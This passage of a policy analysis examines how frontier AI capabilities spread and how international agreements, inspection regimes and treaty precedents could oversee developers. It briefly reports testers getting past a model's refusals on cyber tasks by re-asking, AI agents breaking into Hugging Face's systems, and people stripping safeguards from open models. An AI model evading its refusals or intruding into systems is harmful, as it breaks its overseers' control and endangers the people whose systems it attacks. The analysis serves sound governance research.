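The 3-fold rate is probably too low for a developer that is catching up, because it covers only the first stage of training and leaves out later refinements and anything learned from a rival model's answers. The 16-fold rate is less reliable. Some of its data series contain only two or three models, and the results for individual scores range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Critics also pointed out that developers tune newer models more closely to the tests, and that some newer models do more of their computing when they answer, which training figures don't count. One of those critics still agreed that 3-fold was too low. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.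 Within that range, the fall to $10 million could take from ten months to more than six and a half years.

People with very small budgets may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the past improvement from better methods appears only in large training runs. In very small runs, ten years of better methods may have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 20, compared with 22,000 in an earlier estimate.

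Costs are also falling for people who use models without training them. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has dropped 5- to 10-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

The same example shows the performance effect. At the 6-fold rate, a group with $10 million could in 2.6 years train a model as capable as one that costs $1 billion today. By then, a developer still spending $1 billion would have a model that would cost $100 billion to train with today's methods, so the ratio between their resources would still be 100 to one. But the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued while the small group's budget stayed the same, the ratio would exceed 6,000 to one.

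### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its grip

Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law and China's draft export rules both use 10²⁶. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training begins, when nobody knows how capable it will be.

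Epoch's estimates show how quickly the link between computing and capability changes. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are the least certain.

| Model | First released | Training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version (open) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
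| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

A training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers GPT-4 but misses Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. Compute can be a poor guide to capability even among models released in the same month. Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much as Qwen3-235B and scored almost the same. Within six months of GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came close to matching it with about a tenth of the compute. This is a faster fall in the compute needed for similar performance than any of the three rates in the cost example, though one pair of models doesn't establish a trend.

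A model's training is also becoming a less complete measure of what it can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that no single test score can fully describe a frontier model, because the score depends on how much computing power the tester lets the model use during the test. Two developers with identical models could therefore have quite different capabilities if one could afford to run its model for much longer on each problem.

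Lawmakers can raise or lower a threshold, depending on its purpose. It would have to rise about fivefold a year to keep covering only the largest training runs, but it would have to fall to keep covering a fixed level of danger. At the rate of 6-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, slightly less compute than DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. The rule would then cover many more developers.

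A high computing threshold is still useful for catching new dangers early, since the developers with the most computing power will probably encounter them first. It is much less useful for tracking those dangers as they spread. A rule meant to do that would need to require tests of what models can do, or let officials add models by name.

### Training spread over the internet

Counting chips in large data centres would miss a group that trained a model at many small sites connected by the internet. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips must exchange their results after every step, and home or office connections are thousands of times slower than the cables inside a data centre. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send the others a compressed summary of what changed.

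The results so far are modest. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1 on machines in several countries. The model had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion fragments of text, which by the usual rule of thumb took 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, had 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion fragments, or roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. That is eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 used, but only about 1/250 of the amount for the hypothetical trillion-weight model used earlier and about 1/1,000 of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

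Spreading training across many sites doesn't reduce the amount of computation needed. A network with 1,000 H100s would need nine and a half years to train the trillion-weight model, even if its slow connections caused no delay. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training a large model can take tens of thousands of chips working in parallel, whereas tens are enough to serve even the largest models. An alliance of mid-sized data centres could perhaps reach the frontier through distributed training, but volunteers with gaming PCs almost certainly couldn't. For now, a group that wants to avoid oversight can much more easily download a model that someone else has trained.

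### Distillation and theft

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The stronger model works through many problems, and the weaker one learns to reproduce its solutions, which is usually cheaper than discovering them again. The weaker model's developer only needs customer access to the stronger model. This may help explain why followers catch up faster than improvements in training methods alone would allow.

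Distillation requires a stronger model that someone has already paid to develop, so it speeds up the followers but keeps them dependent on the leader. It also copies some skills better than others. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on software exploits. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for exploits, because a rival would then have few useful answers to train on.

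Developers can limit distillation by choosing their customers, watching for accounts that collect answers in bulk and showing less of the model's reasoning. When Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for selected organisations, it also made the model harder to copy. Such measures probably slow a determined rival rather than stop it, since any useful service has to give answers that a rival could use for training.

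A thief who takes a model's weights gets its whole capability at once. Pilz, Heim and Brown list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal them. People with legitimate access can also leak weights. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online.

Stolen weights may not spread far, because a state that took them would have good reason to keep them secret. For an oversight body, a secret theft could be worse than publication, since it wouldn't know that the state had the model. The thief wouldn't get the staff who could build the next version, so the stolen model would lose value as better ones were developed.

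### The dispute over published weights

The main argument against publishing a dangerous model is that its release is irreversible. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to improve safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Misusing an open model may not require altering its weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

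AISI also lists benefits of open weights. People who run a model themselves don't have to send their data to its developer, can adapt the model to their own work, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs direct access to the weights. When the weights are open, outsiders can inspect a model in this way without asking the developer's permission.

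Open models also reduce dependence on a few companies and on the government that can direct them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost it overnight, but no government order could have removed GLM-5.2 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. However, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) studied llama.cpp, a widely used free program for running models on ordinary computers, and found that local use "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling", because users still depend on whoever trains and releases the next model.

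It is harder to settle whether open models help defenders or attackers more. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that criminals can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different defenders. A technology company with skilled staff can start using a new model within days, but many hospitals and small firms take months to install ordinary updates.

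The computing power needed to run models at large scale also limits misuse, because data centres can monitor their customers. Falling prices are weakening this limit. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

The strongest case is for treating models differently according to what they can do. Publishing a model that adds little to existing dangers brings most of the benefits at low risk. Publishing one that could help people make biological weapons could cause enormous harm, and no later rule could retrieve the copies. Current American policy doesn't make this distinction for open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework covers certain closed models but so far excludes open ones.

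### What an individual can do today

The practical limits are mostly financial. The training cost in the third row assumes that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. At that speed, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about four million chip-hours.

| Who | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a good gaming PC | Running and modifying a model with up to about 40 billion weights | Running the largest open models at a useful speed |
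| A person or small group renting chips | Running GLM-5.2, which needs at least six H100s even in compressed form | Training a comparable model from the beginning |
| A company with tens of millions of dollars | A final training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, for about $10 million in rent | The experiments and staff needed to reach the frontier first |
| A leading open-weight developer | Matching most closed models within about four to seven months | Serving as many users as the largest American companies |

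An individual can therefore own a copy of a model whose test scores would have been among the best in the world six to twelve months earlier, remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored. With rented chips, the same person can run the best open models and get closer to the frontier. These models give someone with some technical skill considerable help in finding and exploiting software flaws, though tests so far don't show that a complete beginner could use them to break into a well-defended network.

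An individual can't train a frontier model, or obtain one that its developer has withheld unless someone leaks or steals it. One person also can't afford the computing power to run very large numbers of strong agents for long. These limits protect against new capabilities for some months after they appear, and for longer if developers withhold the weights of their most dangerous models.

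## How the number of capable actors changes what an agreement can achieve

How much the spread of capabilities weakens an agreement depends on the task. The effect is greater on tasks where one careless actor can spoil the result for everyone than on those where one capable actor can do the work for all.

### Three kinds of collective good

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Each of them therefore has a reason to free-ride, or leave the effort to others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for turning separate contributions into a shared result:

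- Under the summation rule, everyone gets the total of all contributions.
- Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides.
- Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

Suppose five developers put 9, 9, 8, 7 and 2 units of effort into safety. The result is 35 if their efforts add up (summation), 2 if only the lowest effort counts (weakest-link) and 9 if only the highest counts (best-shot). If the last developer raises its effort from 2 to 7, the result grows by a seventh under summation, more than triples under weakest-link and stays the same under best-shot.

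The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country where the disease survives can reinfect the others. The polio vaccines were a best-shot good, which the United States developed for itself and the whole world then used. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, wherever they happen.

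AI oversight includes tasks of all three kinds.

| Task | What determines the result | What one more capable holder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing any dangerous release | The least careful holder | Another possible source of a release |
| Producing a safety method | The most successful research team | Another chance of success |
| Funding independent evaluation | The total that everyone pays | Another possible contributor |

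A safety method protects people only where developers use it. One group's success is enough to invent the method (a best-shot task), but full protection depends on every developer adopting it, including the least careful (a weakest-link task).

Hirshleifer concluded that free-riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more under best-shot. If the weakest contributor does less, it also lowers its own benefit, whereas under best-shot everyone can wait for someone else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments. This seems encouraging for preventing dangerous releases, but AI differs from the simple case in two ways.

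The burden of effort varies widely among holders of AI capabilities. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* showed that under the weakest-link rule, a system's reliability depends on the participant who gains least from it relative to that burden, because nobody has a reason to do more than that participant. Adding identical participants doesn't change reliability. If their burdens differ, each newcomer may be the least willing yet, so reliability falls as the group grows. Under summation it rises, because a newcomer may be the participant with the lightest burden.

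The last holdout in AI also has a different incentive from the last country with smallpox. Smallpox eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to finish, because it could then stop vaccinating. An AI developer whose rivals have all paused could take their customers, which gives it a strong reason to continue. Barrett's later book, *Why cooperate?*, treats "mutual restraint" separately from weakest links, and a pause in AI development seems to be a case of mutual restraint, even though one breach could spoil it.

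Best-shot goods, which need only one capable provider, may go unprovided if no country gains enough to pay for them alone. Barrett points out that a country will probably provide such a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as with the polio vaccines. Diseases that threaten only poor countries got far less research. AI developers will probably pay for safety methods that protect their own products, but governments may have to fund methods that mainly help others, such as tools for inspecting a foreign data centre.

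### The chance that everyone complies

The number of capable actors matters most when an agreement aims to prevent dangerous releases. The calculations here are illustrative, because nobody knows how reliably developers would follow an international rule. Several leading developers have adopted similar voluntary safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these work over time.

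Suppose that *n* holders each comply with probability *p* and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them comply is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that each holder complies | 2 holders | 5 holders | 10 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

If each holder has a 98 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 90 per cent with five holders and about 36 per cent with fifty. For fifty holders to match five, each would need a 99.8 per cent chance of complying. The chance of full compliance also falls over time. If 98 per cent is each holder's chance for a single year, five holders have about a 36 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a breach, the same as fifty holders over one year.

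An open-weight model can easily have 1,000 holders. Even if each one independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of following a rule, there is only a 37 per cent chance that none of them breaks it.

### Adding home states

International agreements usually reach companies through governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each state to regulate its own developers. Any estimate of what such an agreement can achieve then has to account for both the states and the developers within them.

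Let there be *k* states with *m* developers each. A state enforces the rule with probability *q*. Each of its developers complies with probability *p* if the state enforces the rule and *r* if it doesn't. The chance that every developer complies is:

(*q·p*ᵐ + (1 − *q*)*·r*ᵐ)ᵏ

Take two states with five developers each, and set *q* at 0.9, *p* at 0.98 and *r* at 0.8.

1. If a state enforces the rule, all five of its developers comply with probability 0.98⁵, or 0.904.
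2. If it doesn't, they all comply with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328.
3. Weighting these by the chance of enforcement gives 0.9 × 0.904 + 0.1 × 0.328, or 0.846.
4. For both states together, the chance is 0.846², or about 72 per cent.

That average covers three different situations. If both states enforce the rule, the chance of full compliance is 82 per cent. If only one does, it is 30 per cent, because the other's refusal frees five developers at once. If neither does, it is 11 per cent.

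Working through two states makes negotiation much simpler, since two parties have to agree instead of ten. It raises the chance of full compliance only slightly, to 72 per cent from the 68 per cent expected if the same ten developers were in ten separate states, each enforcing with the same probability. With two states, at least one would fail to enforce the rule 19 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for ten states, but each failure would leave half the industry without enforcement instead of one developer.

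Better diplomacy alone wouldn't solve the problem, because even if both governments always enforced the rule, the chance would rise only from 72 to 82 per cent. If the governments remained unreliable but developers always obeyed one that enforced the rule, the chance would rise to 87 per cent. An oversight body would therefore gain from improving inspections inside member states as well as from keeping the states committed. Neither measure would help much with people who have already downloaded a model.

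### When the assumptions fail

Capable actors influence one another's decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 study, found that players considered their opponent's earlier behaviour and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. One developer's breach of an agreement could therefore lead others to breach it too, especially those trying to catch up.

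When holders tend to comply or break the rule together, full compliance can become more likely even though the average holder is no more reliable. Suppose each of fifty holders complies with probability 99 per cent in nine years out of ten, and 89 per cent in a tense tenth year. The average is 98 per cent, and the chance that all fifty comply in a randomly chosen year is 54 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if each holder independently had a 98 per cent chance of complying every year. But the breaches are concentrated in the tense year, when five or six holders would break the rule on average. An inspectorate that could handle only one case at a time might be overwhelmed just when governments trusted each other least.

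A breach also need not cause a catastrophe. If one breach in ten did, fifty holders who were each 98 per cent likely to comply would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If every breach were catastrophic, achieving about the same chance would require cutting the number of holders from fifty to five. An oversight body could therefore offset some of the risk from additional holders by finding breaches early and limiting the damage. This works for an unauthorised training run, which a government can stop, but hardly at all once someone has published the weights.

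Capable actors also differ in size. A limit on the total computing power used for frontier training could still work if a university breached it, but probably not if OpenAI did. But if the danger is that someone will publish a model that helps people make a pathogen, the smallest actor can do as much harm as the largest.

### How rivals affect each other's caution

So far, *p* has been fixed, but competition may lower it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

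A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s·e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in a race it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the safety level at which no team wants to change course:

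*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

More rivals mean less safety, because a team with a smaller chance of winning has less to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
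|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close does so to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk wherever there is any. Adding teams can occasionally lower it too. With μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

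The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its level of safety once and feels the same enmity towards every other team. Real developers release AI systems repeatedly and can react to each other. It is also unclear which actors to count as players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too.

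A more recent model also links more competitors to greater danger. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least:

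*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of being early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures for three laboratories, the minimum is 0.083. If a common rule applies to all three, the minimum is 0.0025, because no laboratory can gain on the others.

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. With three laboratories under a common rule, it is 6 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size. If each new laboratory adds a hazard of its own, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

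A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also notes that the White House Accord sets no limit on speed. In the model, the Accord's audits could reduce risk but would not change each company's reason to race.

Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If getting ahead of safety research carries little risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and at high risk only restraint is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium.

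Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' result on information, but they model a single race, in which a team can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that meet repeatedly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can use it to deter cheating.

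An international agreement is closer to the repeated case, so secrecy is probably the greater danger. An oversight body could still reduce the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe if it confirmed that every developer is within an agreed limit but did not publish how close each one is to its rivals.

### Few holders are easier to watch and harder to do without

Concentration makes monitoring practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argued that international governance could focus on five to ten very large companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The argument depends on frontier training continuing to need huge, visible data centres, and would weaken if better methods greatly reduced the computing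 power needed or if distributed training improved.

Suppose an inspectorate can make 20 visits a year, and each visit has a 50 per cent chance of finding an existing breach. With five developers, it can visit each four times, which gives a 94 per cent chance of catching a particular offender. With fifty developers, it can visit fewer than half, and the chance falls to 20 per cent.

Small groups also find it easier to punish a breach. Barrett explains that a threat works only if it would hurt the offender and the others would be better off carrying it out than ignoring the breach. Two countries can each promise to cut pollution only as long as the other does. In a large group, ending the agreement over one breach would hurt too many members that had kept their promises, so the offender may not believe the threat.

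When a few parties hold most of the capability, each can demand large concessions for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if the industrial countries that joined accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States declined to ratify it, the other industrial countries couldn't reach that share without Russia. According to Barrett, negotiators had also weakened the protocol to persuade countries to join.

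The United States has a stronger position in AI than it had in climate policy. An agreement on computing power that left it out would miss most of the world's chips. China could block an effective rule on published model weights, because most of the leading open-weight developers are based there. Either government could use that power to weaken the terms for everyone.

Other states can sometimes use payments or trade restrictions to bring a reluctant state into an agreement. The amended Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, paid developing countries the extra cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. This would be harder with the United States or China, since few others could offer either country enough money or threaten to cut it off from a market it couldn't do without.

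As capabilities spread to more actors, each one has less power to block an agreement that depends on their combined contributions. For example, if an evaluation fund needed four-fifths of the possible contributions, it could succeed without one of five equal contributors, or without ten of fifty. Agreements to prevent dangerous releases don't benefit in this way, because each new actor that stays outside the agreement can defeat it alone.

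## How an international body could bind companies: through states, through markets or directly

An international agreement needs a legal way to bind every developer it covers. The developers' home states can promise to control them. Countries where they sell and suppliers of their chips can set conditions. Developers can also make their own promises, but this is the weakest way to bind them.

| Route | Who signs | Who or what is checked | What follows a breach | Distribution of capability it needs |
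|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection through states | States | Declared sites, including private ones | Member states decide; serious cases go to the UN Security Council | Stocks or plants that governments can find and count |
| Certification of jurisdictions | States | Each state's rules and regulators | Other members restrict trade | Developers in many countries, none of them indispensable to the rest |
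| EU AI Act | Nobody, since it is EU law | Developers that offer models in the EU | Fines, or removal from the EU market | Developers that need European customers |
| Chip supply and joint development | States, with companies joining a shared project | National regulators, data centres and chips | Loss of access to new chips | A few very large developers that depend on a few chip makers |
| A limit on training | States, led by the United States and China | Chips, training runs and researchers | Diplomacy, then sanctions, then disruption | Computing power that states can locate and supervise |
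| Company promises | Companies | Whatever the company agrees to open | Bad publicity, or damages under a contract | A few developers with reputations to protect |

### When a state answers for a company

In international law, a company's acts do not normally count as acts of its home state. The UN's International Law Commission set out the generally accepted rules in 2001. A state is responsible for a company's acts when the company exercises public powers on its behalf, or acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for a private act that it later adopts as its own.

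Owning shares in a company is not enough to make a state responsible for what the company does, and even heavy support may not be. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, financed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court did not hold the United States responsible for all their abuses, because it had no proof that Washington controlled the operations in which they happened.

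If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Brazilian ministry during a test that no official had ordered, the United States would probably not be legally responsible for the break-in itself. It would be responsible if the Pentagon had directed the operation.

A state can also be at fault for its own failure to act. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible after fumes from a privately owned smelter damaged land in Washington State. States have a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other countries. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and an oversight body's standards could help define it.

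A treaty can make states responsible for what private companies do. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for private activities in space and must authorise and supervise them. The United States is therefore responsible to other countries for SpaceX's rockets, but no similar rule covers the AI models that SpaceX's subsidiary makes.

An AI treaty could copy the rule in space law that makes states responsible for what their companies do, or it could merely require states to pass and enforce a law. The choice would matter most when a company broke the rules in secret. Its government could say it had done its part if the treaty required only a law, but would be responsible for the violation under the space rule and so have a stronger reason to look for it.

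### Nuclear inspection and the five exceptions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All five had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, whoever owns it.

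A private electricity company reports its uranium and plutonium to a national authority, which sends the accounts to the IAEA. The company itself signs no agreement with the agency. Inspectors then visit the plant to see whether any material is missing. They count fuel assemblies, take measurements and check the seals and cameras they left last time. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much.

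These checks missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to undeclared places, but only in states that accept it.

If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. As Trager and colleagues note, the agency only refers violations, and the Council may or may not act. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, but in 1993 it only called on North Korea to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

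The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only at facilities they offer. Each lists civilian sites under a voluntary agreement, and the IAEA selects a few to inspect. The United States and Britain made the first offers in 1967, after West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not those of their competitors.

An AI treaty on this pattern would put most of the inspections in the wrong countries. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, would choose which of their data centres to open to inspectors. Inspectors would have full access in Finland and Norway, which have no frontier developers. Such a treaty might stop new countries from building frontier AI, but it would do little about the models that led Finland and Norway to ask for a new institution.

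### How the chemical treaty reaches private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better model for AI because all its members have the same basic duties and its negotiators expected to deal with private industry. A member must destroy the chemical weapons it owns and any others "in any place under its jurisdiction or control".

Members must also make sure that people and companies use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. VERTIC, a group that helps states carry out treaties, explains in its guide *National Implementation Measures* that members must therefore regulate the relevant activities and pass criminal laws. A company that breaks the rules therefore faces its own country's courts.

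Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a national authority that deals with companies. Britain's works with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law requires companies, universities and individuals who handle certain chemicals to report on their work and to admit inspectors from the treaty's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). NACWC's *Information About the Convention* describes the same combination of national reporting and international inspection in India.

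The rules depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much of it industry uses:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. Anyone in Britain who makes, holds or uses them needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025. The whole country may hold no more than one tonne.
- Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses. Companies declare what they did with them in the past year and what they expect to do in the next.
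- Plants that make other organic chemicals come under the inspection rules if they produce more than 200 tonnes a year. The limit is 30 tonnes for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

In 2025, 66 British organisations declared large-scale production in the last category, and the OPCW inspected three such sites. At one of them, inspectors took samples to check that the work matched the declaration. If each organisation had one site and inspectors were equally likely to choose any of them, a site would be inspected about once every 22 years on average. At the 2024 rate of six inspections a year, it would be inspected about once every 11 or 12 years.

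The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The inspections were of 130 plants making general organic chemicals, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 11 Schedule 1 sites and 10 Schedule 3 sites. The organisation planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The UK government supported returning to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). But the director-general warned in March that poor security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing even the 2026 plan. Late payments by members had also forced it to take €3 million from its reserves the year before.

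An AI inspectorate would have far fewer places to visit than one for chemicals. With 200 inspections a year, it could visit each of the five American developers with the most compute 40 times. National authorities could collect declarations of large training runs and data centres much as they do for chemicals. The thresholds would need updating more often, though, because the capability that a fixed amount of training compute can produce keeps rising, while 200 tonnes of a chemical stay equally dangerous from year to year.

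The chemical system also depends heavily on honest declarations. Since 2014 the OPCW has reported 26 problems with what Syria declared, and only seven had been resolved by March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been part of the Syrian programme. The government that replaced the Assad regime has cooperated, but when inspectors went to a military base in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been taken away a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard that destroyed them.

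Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can't open an investigation into alleged chemical attacks on their own initiative. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the director-general reminded members that only they could take decisive action. Members can suspend another member's rights, as they did with Syria's vote in 2021, or take a case to the Security Council. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state at short notice, but none did so in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI body with the same rules might hear of a dangerous training run and have to wait for a government to complain before it could investigate.

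### Why the biological inspectorate never came into being

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. By 2001 they had a draft under which states would declare certain laboratories and production plants, and inspectors would visit some of them at random and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

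Industry contributed to the success of the chemical treaty and the failure of the biological protocol. American chemical makers took part in trial inspections and supported ratification, partly because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The American drug companies' trade association opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. Visitors might learn valuable secrets from a microbe strain or the order of steps in a process, and the companies would lose no comparable trade if the protocol failed. It is hard to say how much their opposition mattered, since the US government also had strong objections.

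AI developers have more in common with the drug companies. A competitor could gain a great deal from a glimpse of their training methods, and at present developers would lose no exports if their country stayed out of a treaty. Inspectors can't ignore even a small culture of bacteria, because it can grow into a large stock, and a single copy of a model's weights can similarly be copied any number of times.

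### Certifying countries instead of companies

The drug companies lacked a reason to support a treaty, but trade restrictions could give AI companies such a reason. These restrictions are central to the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed. The organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them, but it would not ordinarily inspect companies.

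The closest precedent is probably the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It assesses each country's laws and enforcement, then publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries as riskier, which puts pressure on those countries' governments. Trager and colleagues also used civil aviation and shipping as models.

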